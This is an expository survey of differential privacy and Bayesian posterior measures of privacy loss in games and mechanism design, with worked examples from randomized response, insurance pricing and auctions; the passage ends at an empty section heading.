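# Differential privacy and posterior-based measures of privacy loss in games and multi-agent settings

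## Secrets, observers and the definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing results computed from personal data. A computation meets it if changing any one person's data changes the probability of every possible result by at most a fixed factor. Computer scientists proposed it in 2006, after older methods of anonymising data had repeatedly failed. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) describes two failures of such methods. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney used postcode, birth date and gender to match medical records without names to voter rolls, and researchers at the US Census Bureau later reconstructed individual records from the published tables of the 2010 census. The Bureau now uses differential privacy, as do Google, Apple and Microsoft. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*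 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives the US standards agency NIST's advice on judging such systems.

Another way to measure privacy is to compare what an observer believed about a person before seeing some piece of information with what the observer believes afterwards. This approach is closely related to differential privacy, but the two can give different answers about the same event. Games, in the technical sense of situations where each person's result depends on what the others do, illustrate this well. People in games often choose their actions knowing that somebody will draw conclusions from them.

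### A secret, an action and an observer

An agent has a private fact, called the agent's type, such as an illness or the most the agent would pay in an auction. The agent takes an action or makes a report. A mechanism, which is a rule that may involve chance, turns people's data or reports into an output. An observer sees the output and draws conclusions about the agent's type. The observer may be an outsider reading a published table, the organiser who collected the data, or another player.

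Before seeing anything, the observer assigns a probability to each possible type. These probabilities are the prior, and the revised ones after the output are the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of one type divided by the probability of another:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the output if the agent has one type, divided by its probability if the agent has the other. It depends on how the output is produced, whereas the prior odds depend on what the observer already knew. An output that is three times as likely from a smoker as from a non-smoker triples the odds that the person smokes, whatever the prior odds were.

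In a game, the agent has some control over the likelihood ratio. *Privacy Games* (Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan, 2014) gives an example with two types of driver. A car insurer offers a driver a free coupon for either an eyewear shop or a day at the races. Drivers with bad eyesight want the first, and drivers who like speed want the second. The insurer wants to know the driver's type, and the driver's choice of coupon is a clue. In one version, the insurer then guesses the type, and the driver pays the insurer one unit if the guess is right.

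This is a Bayesian game because chance draws the driver's type from a distribution that both sides know, and only the driver learns the result. A strategy specifies what each type does. It is pure if each type always takes one action, and mixed if some type chooses at random with fixed probabilities. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can raise their expected payoff, given their beliefs about the other's type, by changing only their own strategy.

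Suppose the two types are equally likely and the matching coupon is worth 2 to either type of driver. Then there is an equilibrium in which drivers ask for the coupon they want and the insurer believes them. An honest driver gets a coupon worth 2 and pays 1, for a net gain of 1. A driver who lied would pay nothing but get a useless coupon, for a net gain of 0. This is a separating equilibrium, because the insurer's posterior assigns probability 1 to the driver's true type.

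If the coupon is worth only 0.5, honesty is no longer an equilibrium, because an honest driver would lose 0.5 on balance, while a driver whose lie the insurer believed would lose nothing. Always lying is not an equilibrium either, because the insurer would infer the opposite of each request. In one equilibrium, both types choose their request by a fair coin toss, and the insurer takes the request at face value three times in four. The request then carries no information, so the insurer is right half the time whatever it does. The driver loses 0.25 on average whether the request is honest or not, and so has no reason to stop randomizing. Neither player values privacy for its own sake, and whether the request reveals the driver's type depends only on the coupon's value.

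### The definition

Differential privacy also works through likelihood ratios, but it starts from a mechanism that somebody has designed and a database with one record per person. Two databases are neighbouring if they differ in one person's record. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the paper that introduced the idea, call a mechanism M ε-differentially private if, for all neighbouring databases x and x′ and every set S of outputs,

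Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

Because x and x′ are interchangeable, the ratio of the two probabilities must lie between e^−ε and e^ε. At ε = 0 the output has the same distribution whatever the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. One person's record can change a probability by up to about 10% at ε = 0.1, a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1, and a factor of 148 at ε = 5. Dwork and colleagues treat the choice of ε as a policy question and call ε the privacy loss. Other writers use that name for the logarithm of the ratio at a particular output, which ε then bounds.

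The probabilities in the definition come only from the mechanism's randomness, not from a prior over databases. Unless a mechanism ignores the data, it has to randomise, because a rule that always publishes the exact answer fails for every finite ε. The guarantee holds however much an observer already knows. Schmutte and Yoder (2026), in *Information Design for Differential Privacy*, put the same condition in terms of beliefs. A mechanism is ε-differentially private exactly when no output can change the observer's log odds between two neighbouring databases by more than ε. If the observer treats different people's types as independent, this also limits the shift in odds about any one person's type.

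Definitions of neighbouring datasets vary. Some writers add or remove a record, some replace one, and some set one to a default value. The choice affects the privacy parameter. Dwork and colleagues show that a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record implies one of 2ε for replacing a record. In a game, everybody usually knows who is playing and the secret is a player's type, so replacement is the natural definition.

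Many practical systems use a weaker condition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which allows a small additive slack:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

It is easy to underestimate how small δ has to be. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, consider a mechanism that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's record. Changing one record alters any probability by at most 1/n, so the mechanism satisfies the weaker condition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it always exposes someone. They find the condition meaningful when δ is below roughly ε²/n. For a million people and ε = 0.1, this bound is one in a hundred million.

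Even when δ is suitable, the pair (ε, δ) does not distinguish graceful failures of privacy from catastrophic ones. Gaussian noise satisfies only the weaker condition, with δ > 0, but it never lets an attacker become certain. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026) calls this a graceful failure, and calls the failure catastrophic when a mechanism sometimes releases a true record outright.

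### Who adds the noise

In the central model, people give their true data to a trusted collector, who computes a result and adds noise before publishing it. The guarantee limits what readers of the result can learn, but not what the collector can learn, because the collector sees the true data. In the local model, each person randomises their own data before sending it, so the guarantee also limits what the collector can learn. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) compares the two models and traces the local one to a survey technique that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. Warner wanted to encourage honest answers to embarrassing questions, since people have less reason to lie if they know that chance will scramble their answers.

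Machines can also add noise to the information they transmit. *The Cost of Differential Privacy in Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) studies this option for agents with different objectives that control a shared system over time. Games also need a guarantee between the central and local ones, because each player must receive a result that depends on their own report. Joint differential privacy provides this by limiting how much the results sent to all the other players, taken together, reveal about that report.

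Warner's technique, now called randomized response, is the simplest local mechanism. Suppose each person in a survey on tax evasion gives the true answer with probability 0.75 and otherwise gives the false one. An evader then answers "yes" with probability 0.75, and anyone else does so with probability 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 3 for a "yes" and 1/3 for a "no", so the mechanism is ε-differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.10.

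The collector can still estimate the total. If k of n people are evaders, the expected number of "yes" answers is n/4 + k/2, so doubling the number of "yes" answers and subtracting n/2 gives k on average. With 10,000 respondents, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 87 people. A trusted collector offering the same ε could count the true answers and add noise from the Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential curve, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 people. The trusted collector's error does not depend on the size of the survey, whereas the error under the local method, in which people randomize their own answers, grows with the square root of the survey's size. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues prove that for some learning tasks, local methods need exponentially more data.

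### One guarantee, different beliefs

An observer who sees one respondent's "yes" triples the odds they assign to that respondent evading tax. If the observer began by thinking evasion as likely as not, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75. If the observer began at a probability of 0.01, perhaps because one person in a hundred in that population evades tax, the odds go from 1:99 to 3:99, and the probability rises only to about 0.029.

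| Prior probability of evasion | After a "yes" | After a "no" | Posterior ÷ prior after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 2.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.036 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 1.07 |

The value of ε is the same in every row, but the observer's beliefs are very different. Which row shows the greatest privacy loss from a "yes" depends on the measure. The rise in probability is largest in the row that starts at 0.50, where the observer's belief moves by 25 percentage points. The ratio of posterior to prior is largest in the row that starts at 0.01, where the probability nearly triples. De Fondeville uses that ratio as a measure of disclosure risk and shows that under ε-differential privacy it can never exceed e^ε, which here is 3. The ratio is close to this bound when the observer barely suspected the respondent, and far below it when the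 observer was already almost certain. Rival accounts of privacy disagree about whether a measure of privacy loss should register these differences or ignore them as facts about the observer.

### A strategy as a mechanism

Randomized response is a procedure written by a survey designer, but a driver who tosses a coin to decide about the insurer's coupons is likewise turning a private type into a visible action with certain probabilities. Chen and colleagues use this similarity to compute an ε for play in a game. For each action and each pair of types, they divide the probability that one type chooses the action by the probability that the other type does. The ε is the logarithm of the largest such ratio.

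When the coupon is worth 2 and drivers ask honestly, each action has probability 1 for one type of driver and 0 for the other, so ε is infinite. In the coin-tossing equilibrium, the ratio of these probabilities is 1, so ε is 0. A driver who asked for the matching coupon with probability 3/4 would be playing randomized response with ε = ln 3. ε is calculated as in the survey, but here it results from the players' incentives, and changing the coupon's price can move it from one extreme to the other.

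A game can also contain a designed mechanism. *The Strange Case of Privacy in Equilibrium Models* (Cummings, Ligett and colleagues, 2015) studies a consumer who decides whether to buy a product and an advertiser who sees a noisy record of the decision, correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The parameter ε limits how much the record reveals about the purchase. How much it reveals about the consumer's type also depends on which consumers choose to buy, and consumers make that choice knowing how noisy the record will be.

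There are three main views of what the consumer, the driver or the survey respondent loses. The view behind differential privacy is that the loss is the effect of one person's data on the probabilities of what others see. The posterior-based view is that the loss is the change in what an observer believes, which can be quantified with measures such as relative entropy and mutual information. *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (2026) applies this view to an imagined eavesdropper with a stake in guessing the data. Cummings and colleagues build a third view into their model, that people lose privacy only to the extent that they end up worse off in later dealings because of what others learn.

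## The view that privacy loss is the effect of one person's data on what is released

The case for differential privacy begins with the failure of a more ambitious goal. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius defined a disclosure as taking place when published statistics let somebody determine a fact about a person more accurately than would be possible without them. Dwork's 2006 paper *Differential Privacy*, which introduced the term, restates this as the goal that access to a database should teach nothing about an individual that one could not learn without access. Dalenius did not expect statisticians to achieve it. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) quotes his remark that eliminating disclosure was "not operationally feasible", since it would rule out too many kinds of statistics.

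Cryptographers set a similar goal for encryption in the 1980s. Their standard, semantic security, requires that an eavesdropper who intercepts an encrypted message learn nothing about its contents that they could not have worked out without it. Encryption can meet this standard under reasonable assumptions about computing power, but Dwork and Moni Naor proved that useful statistics cannot meet the equivalent one.

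### Why no useful release can meet Dalenius's goal

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, introduce their proof with an example. Suppose that a person's exact height is sensitive, and that a database yields the average height of women of each nationality. An observer has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The observer learns little from this remark alone, but can combine it with the database to work out Gross's exact height, even if Gross's own record is not in the database.

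The proof generalizes this example to any useful release. It relies on side information, meaning whatever the observer knows from other sources.

1. A useful release lets readers learn the answers to some questions about the data that they could not have predicted. Write these answers as a string of zeros and ones.
2. Choose a secret about somebody, also written in zeros and ones, that an observer could not guess from the release alone.
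3. Distil from the answers a string that is as long as the secret and looks random. Cryptographers have a standard tool for this, called a randomness extractor. It works here if the answers are hard enough to guess. For a secret of ℓ bits, the best guess at the full set of answers must succeed with a probability somewhat below 2^−3ℓ.
4. Compare the secret with the random-looking string bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If the secret is 1011 and the string is 0110, the result is 1101. Give this result to the observer as side information, together with the settings of the extractor.

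The side information, 1101, is useless by itself because any four-bit secret could have produced it. The release is also harmless by itself. But an observer who has both can compute 0110, reverse the comparison and recover the secret, 1011.

The attack also works against noisy releases, including differentially private ones, provided they are accurate enough to be useful. Because of the noise, whoever prepares the side information can't predict exactly which answers the observer will see. Dwork and Naor solve this with a fuzzy extractor, which produces the same random-looking string from any set of answers close enough to the original.

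Dwork and Naor admit that their observer is "arguably contrived", since nobody is likely to come across side information tailored to a particular release. But they conclude that any guarantee must account for side information, because "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Published statistics have no equivalent of the key that lets only the recipient read an encrypted message, so whatever informs the researcher also informs the attacker. The theorem rules out an absolute guarantee against observers who may know anything, but differential privacy is not the only alternative. One could also restrict what observers are assumed to know, as some posterior-based definitions do.

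### The smoker who never took part

A more ordinary example leads to the same conclusion without contrived side information. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) imagines a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer, leading an insurer to raise the premiums of Mary, a smoker. The insurer would have done so whether or not Mary's data were in the study, because it needed only the finding and the knowledge that she smokes.

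Suppose the insurer had estimated everybody's risk of lung cancer at 3%, and the study finds that it is 10% for smokers and 1% for everyone else. The insurer's estimate for Mary rises from 3% to 10%. By Dalenius's standard this is a disclosure about Mary, and only suppressing the finding would have prevented it. That would also have deprived Mary of a benefit, since in Dwork's story the finding persuades her to join a programme to stop smoking.

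Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, accept that people know more about the smoker after the study than before, and that this may harm the smoker. They deny that the study leaked the smoker's information, because its impact is the same with or without the smoker's record. This is partly a decision about how to use the word "privacy", and a person who cares only about what the insurer believes has no reason to accept it. The same dispute arises over data about relatives, where one person's record reveals a good deal about another. But the distinction matters to a data collector, who can limit the influence of one person's record and still publish the finding, but can prevent inferences about smokers only by giving up the finding.

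Dwork and colleagues explain that some of the same researchers had earlier dealt with the smoking problem by asking what an observer who already knew every record except one could learn about the remaining record. Such an observer can work out the link between smoking and disease from the other records, so the finding does not count as a leak. The new definition needs no assumption about what the observer knows, because it compares the probabilities of outputs.

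### Comparing the world with a person's data to the world without it

Differential privacy replaces Dalenius's goal with a relative guarantee. Any output, including a harmful one, must be almost as likely if a person's record is in the database as if it is not. Dwork (2006) states that a bad disclosure can still happen, but the person is assured that "it will not be the presence of her data that causes it" and that nothing she could have done with her data would have prevented it. She also has little to gain from lying about her data.

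This guarantee concerns the probabilities of outputs, but Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that it has an equivalent in terms of beliefs. Their observer starts with a prior b over whole databases, which may include any side information, even false beliefs. The observer then sees an output t. In the actual world, the mechanism M ran on the database x. In the alternative world, it ran on x₋ᵢ, which is x with person i's record replaced by a fixed default value. Bayes' rule gives a posterior for each world:

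with i's data: b₀(x | t) ∝ b(x) · Pr[M(x) = t]

without i's data: bᵢ(x | t) ∝ b(x) · Pr[M(x₋ᵢ) = t]

The symbol ∝ means equality after scaling the right-hand side so that the probabilities of all databases sum to 1. Since x and x₋ᵢ differ in at most one record, ε-differential privacy keeps the two likelihoods within a factor of e^ε of each other. The scaling can contribute another factor of e^ε, so the two posterior probabilities of any database differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε). Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove that the probabilities of any statement about the data differ between the two worlds by at most e^ε − 1. They also prove a converse for small ε, with a somewhat larger constant.

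At ε = 0.1, if an observer would give a statement a probability of 0.50 without Mary's data, that probability can be at most about 0.55 with it. A probability of 0.01 can rise to at most about 0.012. These limits hold for every prior and every output, but they do not limit how far either posterior can be from the prior. An insurer's estimate for Mary can therefore rise from 3% to 10% without violating them, as long as it would have been close to 10% without her record too.

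The weaker (ε, δ) condition gives less assurance when the observer is badly mistaken. Kasiviswanathan and Smith describe an example by Dwork and Frank McSherry in which an observer is sure that everybody's record is 0, except perhaps the first person's, which is as likely to be 1 as 0. In fact every record is 1. The mechanism publishes the sum with Gaussian noise. With 10,000 people, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−10, the noise has a standard deviation of about 48, so the published sum is close to 10,000. The observer would consider such a sum extremely unlikely whether the first record is 0 or 1, but about 77 times more likely if it is 1, so the observer's odds move from 1:1 to about 77:1. If the mechanism had ignored the first record, the odds would have stayed at 1:1. Laplace noise satisfying the stronger condition could have moved them to no more than about 1.1:1. The Bayesian guarantee for the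 weaker condition therefore covers databases that are typical of the observer's prior, but not every database that may be the real one.

### What follows from bounding the ratio

The definition of differential privacy involves no prior, so a designer does not have to guess what a future observer will know. Dwork and Roth give the example of Netflix, which published film ratings without names. Researchers identified some subscribers by matching the ratings to public reviews on the Internet Movie Database. Under differential privacy, those reviews would have been no more dangerous to a subscriber in the published data than to one outside it.

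**Later processing.** Suppose somebody takes an output o and turns it into a decision z, using any rule that does not consult the original data again. The probability of z is then a weighted sum over outputs:

Pr[z | x] = Σ Pr[z | o] · Pr[M(x) = o]

Replacing x with a neighbouring database changes each term, and therefore the sum, by a factor of at most e^ε. This holds even if the rule involves other databases, unlimited computing power or an insurer's pricing formula. Such a rule can make the output more harmful, but it cannot make the harm depend more strongly on one person's record.

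If a first release is ε₁-differentially private and a second, with fresh randomness, is ε₂-differentially private, the pair is (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private. The probability of seeing both outputs is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Changing one person's data changes these probabilities by factors of at most e^ε₁ and e^ε₂, so it changes their product by a factor of at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). This remains true if an analyst chooses the second question after seeing the first answer.

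Exact statistics have no comparable property. Dwork and Roth describe an attacker who asks how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Both questions concern large groups, yet subtracting one answer from the other reveals X's status. If each answer carries Laplace noise with ε = 0.1, the difference has a standard deviation of 20 people, which hides any single person. An attacker could ask the first question 100 times and average the answers, which would cut the noise from about 14 people to 1.4. But the total ε would then be 10, which reflects the loss of protection by raising the permitted ratio to about 22,000.

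This is why Dwork and colleagues speak of a privacy budget that a sequence of questions uses up. However, adding up the values of ε can overstate the privacy loss. In a table that sorts people into 100 separate categories, changing one person's record alters at most two of the counts. Publishing every count with noise set for ε = 0.1 therefore gives a total ε of 0.2, whereas simple addition would give 10. Addition can also be hard to carry out, because one person's data may be in many databases whose owners do not coordinate. Dwork notes in a 2011 tutorial that these losses accumulate over a lifetime.

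The privacy guarantee for a group weakens as the group grows. If two databases differ in k records, one can be turned into the other by changing one record at a time. Each change alters the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^ε, so k changes alter it by a factor of at most e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, a family of five has a guarantee of 0.5, or a factor of about 1.65. A group of 100 has a guarantee of 10, which is practically worthless. Dwork and Naor consider this appropriate because the release is meant to convey information about large groups.

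The same chain shows why ε cannot be as small as the error probabilities cryptographers usually demand. With 1,000 people and ε = 0.0001, going from a database in which everyone is healthy to one in which everyone is ill changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1, so readers of the output could hardly tell the two databases apart. A useful release needs an ε of at least roughly 1/n for n people, which makes some privacy loss for each participant unavoidable.

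### A bound on future harm

For somebody deciding whether to take part, the most practical consequence is a bound on expected harm. Let c(o) be the expected harm to Mary from output o, which may be a higher premium, embarrassment or anything else that is never negative. Her total expected harm is the sum of Pr[M(x) = o] · c(o) over all outputs. Her participation changes each probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so it raises the sum by at most that factor. The bound holds even if nobody has listed the possible harms in advance.

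Suppose that, if Mary stays out of the study, there is a 2% chance that its results will lead to her losing insurance worth $50,000 to her. Her expected cost is then $1,000.

| ε | Largest factor | Largest expected cost if Mary takes part | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | $1,010 | $10 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | $1,105 | $105 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | $1,649 | $649 |
| 1 | 2.72 | $2,718 | $1,718 |
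| 5 | 148 | $148,413 | $147,413 |

In the last row, the bound is almost three times what Mary has to lose, so it is of no use to her. At ε = 0.1, a payment of $105 would cover the worst case. The slides *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon* propose paying participants on this basis, only for the increase in their expected cost. Non-participants receive nothing, although the study's conclusions may harm them too.

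Unlike the definition, the calculation requires an estimate of the harm Mary would face anyway. If that were $20,000 instead of $1,000, the same ε of 0.1 would allow an increase of about $2,100. The bound also assumes that harm reaches Mary only through the release, so it does not cover a collector who loses the raw records, or an insurer who finds out who joined the study and treats those people differently. Under these conditions, the bound applies to Mary's later dealings, strategic or not, with people who read the results, because their responses are a form of post-processing.

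### The causal reading

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether differential privacy depends on an unstated assumption. Some hold that it works only if different people's records are statistically independent, or only against an observer who already knows all the records but one. Others reply that neither condition appears in the definition. Tschantz and colleagues argue that the two sides are making different comparisons, one about association and the other about causation.

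Their example is a survey about a genetic disease that Ada and her son Byron are thinking of joining. An analyst could compare surveys in which Ada's record is positive with surveys in which it is negative. When Ada's record is positive, it raises the published count, and Byron's record is more likely to be positive and raise the count too. The probability of an output can then differ by a factor of up to e^(2ε) between the two sets of surveys. If the analyst instead changes Ada's record in the database from negative to positive, Byron's record stays the same, and the probability of an output changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

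The first analyst conditions on Ada's record, and the second intervenes on it. Tschantz and colleagues express the second comparison in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where do(Dᵢ = d) means setting person i's record to d by intervention:

Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d′)]

They prove that a mechanism is ε-differentially private exactly when this inequality holds for every person, every pair of values, every output and every distribution of records in the population. The value of ε is the same in both definitions, whereas the equivalence with the Bayesian formulation holds only up to a constant factor in ε. Medical researchers call the ratio of the two probabilities relative risk, a standard measure of the size of an effect. Differential privacy therefore limits the relative risk of every possible output when one record changes.

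The result shows that the causal guarantee does not require independence. Adding independence as a premise also allows a conclusion about how much an observer learns. The guarantee applies to changes in a person's record, not to changes in the facts behind it. If a scientist could change Ada's genes before Byron's birth, both records might change, and the effect on the output could be as large as 2ε. Tschantz and colleagues connect this with McSherry's distinction between secrets "from you", which a person hands over and could have withheld, and secrets "about you", which others may discover without that person's help.

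It can also be hard to decide which data come from a person. Tschantz and colleagues describe a case in which Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, who then link to each other. Deleting Bob's account and his links doesn't remove the link between Alice and Charlie. A mechanism that protects only Bob's account therefore compares the actual network with one that Bob has left, rather than one he never joined. Causal models can express the stronger requirement, but checking it would require a model of how friendships form. A game with several rounds raises the same difficulty, because the other players' later moves are partly caused by an agent's first move.

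Even where it is clear whose data are whose, the causal guarantee covers only the effect of a participant's own data. Tschantz and colleagues consider a neural network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If its makers had trained it with differential privacy, no single participant's photograph would have had much effect on it. Taking part would therefore add almost no risk, but refusing would also give almost no protection, since anyone with the finished network could use it on participants and on people who had refused. A person who objected to the network would have to persuade many other people to refuse as well.

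## How differential privacy is used to design games

The bound on Mary's expected harm from joining a medical study applies equally to expected benefits, so someone who gives false data to a differentially private mechanism cannot expect to gain much. This makes differential privacy useful in mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that work well even when participants have private information and interests of their own. An auctioneer who sets a price based on what buyers say they would pay needs such rules, because buyers have a reason to understate that amount.

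### Small influence, small gains from lying

Ideally, telling the truth would be a dominant strategy, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the other agents do. McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, show that differential privacy comes close to this. Suppose an agent's payoff from each outcome lies between 0 and 1. Let U(truth) be the agent's expected payoff from a true report and U(lie) the expected payoff from some false one, with everybody else's reports held fixed. The lie changes only the probabilities of the outcomes, each by a factor of at most e^ε, so

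U(lie) ≤ e^ε · U(truth)

U(lie) − U(truth) ≤ (e^ε − 1) · U(truth) ≤ e^ε − 1

At ε = 0.1, an agent can gain at most 0.105 by lying, and at ε = 0.01 at most about 0.01. The bound holds for every payoff function in this range and every set of reports by the others, so neither the designer nor the agents need a prior. If five agents coordinate their lies, the group guarantee of 5ε limits each agent's gain to e^(5ε) − 1, which is 0.65 at ε = 0.1 and 0.05 at ε = 0.01.

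In this argument, ε measures how much one report can change the outcome, and a designer makes it small to weaken the incentive to lie. The argument does not depend on secrecy or on anyone's beliefs, so buyers who would willingly publish their valuations have as little to gain from lying as buyers who keep them private. Agents who are harmed by losing privacy need a different model, one that includes that harm in their payoffs.

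### Choosing a price with the exponential mechanism

A count can absorb some noise, but a price often cannot. If 100 buyers would each pay exactly 0.60 for a piece of software, a price of 0.60 earns 60, while a price of 0.61 earns nothing. A single buyer can also shift the most profitable price a long way. McSherry and Talwar therefore introduced the exponential mechanism, which scores every option and then picks one at random, favouring high scores:

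Pr[option s] ∝ exp(ε · score(s) / 2Δ)

Here Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one person's report can change any option's score. Changing one report changes each option's weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). To get probabilities, the mechanism divides each weight by the sum of the weights, which also changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so each probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

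In one example, a seller can make unlimited copies of a program for free and must charge everyone the same price, either 0.5 or 1. Of the buyers, 60% value the program at 1.1 and 40% value it at 0.6. The score of a price is the revenue it would earn according to the buyers' reports. One report can change that revenue by at most 1, so Δ = 1. With 100 honest buyers, the high price would earn 60 and the low price 50. At ε = 0.1, the high price is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely to be chosen as the low one.

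| Buyers | Revenue at price 1 | Revenue at price 0.5 | Probability of price 1 | Gain to one high-value buyer from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 50 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| 400 | 240 | 200 | 0.88 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 0.993 | 0.0002 |

With more buyers, the seller finds the better price more reliably and a buyer gains less by lying. Roth's (2017) lecture notes, *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, which share the original paper's title, give a general bound on the lost revenue. For 100 candidate prices between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponential mechanism comes within about 184 of the best candidate's revenue with 99% probability. A loss of 184 is large with 1,000 buyers but negligible with a million. Roth compares this with an exactly truthful auction whose lost revenue can grow with the square root of the number of buyers. If the exponential mechanism chooses from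 a finer grid of prices as the market grows, its lost revenue grows only with the logarithm of that number.

*Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) applies this method to trade between a seller and a buyer. Its positive results are for algorithms that choose from a finite set of outputs, and it proves impossibility results for more general sets.

### When lying is still the best strategy

The last column of the table shows a gain that is small but never zero. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, use a two-price market of this kind to show how such a gain can reduce the seller's revenue. A buyer who values the program at 1.1 gains 0.1 by buying at the high price and 0.6 at the low one. Claiming a value of 0.6 always makes the low price more likely, whatever the others report, so this lie is a dominant strategy.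 If all 600 high-value buyers in the largest market tell it, the mechanism almost certainly charges 0.5, and the seller earns 500 instead of about 599. If every buyer had a high value and told this lie, the seller would lose half the possible revenue.

The proof of approximate truthfulness has a matching weakness, because it limits what a person can gain by switching between any two reports, not just from the truth to a lie. Every report is therefore nearly optimal, and the proof gives no particular reason to choose the truthful one. Whether this matters in practice depends on whether people would lie for a gain of 0.0002. A mild preference for honesty would be enough to stop them, but a program bidding on someone's behalf might not be designed with one.

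### Punishing lies by imposing an outcome

Nissim and colleagues restore a strict incentive to report truthfully by occasionally making agents act on their reports. They observe that agents often still have a decision to make after the mechanism has chosen, such as whether to buy at the announced price or which of several new schools to attend. With probability 1 − q, their mechanism uses the exponential mechanism and lets agents react freely. With probability q, it ignores the reports, picks an option at random, and forces each agent to react in the way that would be best for the type they reported.

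In the software market, suppose the forced round chooses between the two prices by a fair coin toss. If the price is 1, a buyer who falsely claimed a value of 0.6 is not allowed to buy and loses the 0.1 they would have gained. A buyer who falsely claimed a value of 1.1 must buy and loses 0.4. Honest buyers lose nothing, because the mechanism makes them do what they would have done anyway.

Let γ be the smallest loss that such a round can inflict on a liar when it picks an option that exposes the lie, and let p be the smallest probability of picking such an option. Lying then costs at least q · p · γ on average. For ε below 1, the most it can gain under the exponential mechanism is less than 2ε, a convenient bound on e^ε − 1. Truth-telling is therefore strictly dominant if

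q · p · γ ≥ 2ε

provided that each agent's best reaction depends only on their own type. If it also depends on what others know, as when neighbours share information about a fire risk, truth-telling is still an equilibrium.

With γ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the condition cannot hold at ε = 0.1, because q would have to be 4. At ε = 0.001, q = 0.04 is enough, but the exponential mechanism then needs 100,000 buyers, rather than 1,000, to find the better price with probability 0.993. With that many buyers, the combined mechanism earns about 59,740 on average out of a possible 60,000. Nissim and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of options, the shortfall in average revenue, or whatever else the designer wants to maximise, shrinks in proportion to √(ln n / n) as the number of agents n grows.

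Forcing agents to abide by their reports does not make them report honestly unless each agent's influence on the outcome is also limited. Nissim and colleagues describe a market with n buyers who value a good at either 1/n or slightly more than 1, and a seller who almost always charges the best price given the reports. If everybody claims the low value, everybody pays 1/n. A single honest high-value buyer would push the price up to 1, so nobody has a reason to be honest, even if the seller always enforces the reports.

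The method also needs an objective that no single agent can change much. This excludes the revenue from auctioning one painting, which one rich bidder can change greatly. For any two types, there must be some option to which they would react differently. The designer must also have the authority to stop people from buying, or to send a child to the school nearest the address on the form. As an alternative for designers who can charge or pay agents, Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, add payments to the exponential mechanism to make it exactly truthful.

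### Giving each player personal advice

A posted price is the same for everyone, but a navigation app has to give each driver their own route. Ordinary differential privacy is unsuitable for this because it would require the whole list of routes, including a driver's own, to be almost as likely if that driver had entered a different destination. A driver going to the airport would then get nearly the same advice as if they were going to the beach. *Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization* (2025) adds that agents whose reports barely affect their own results have no incentive to report truthfully.

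Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, solve this problem with joint differential privacy. Let M(t) be the list of messages that the mechanism sends when the agents report types t, and let M(t)₋ᵢ be the same list without agent i's message. The mechanism is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private if, for every agent i, all reports t and t′ that differ only in i's report, and every set B of possible messages to the others,

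Pr[M(t)₋ᵢ ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(t′)₋ᵢ ∈ B] + δ

A driver's recommended route may depend on their destination in any way. As long as the driver keeps that route private, the other drivers learn little about the destination, even if they all compare their routes.

This weaker condition, joint differential privacy, does not imply approximate truthfulness. A mechanism that pays each agent whatever the agent asks for satisfies it perfectly, since no agent's payment depends on another's request, yet every agent has a reason to exaggerate. Joint differential privacy prevents agents from gaining by influencing what others do, but it doesn't prevent them from gaining by changing their own message. Kearns and colleagues prevent this by requiring that the messages form an equilibrium.

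### A mediator for large games

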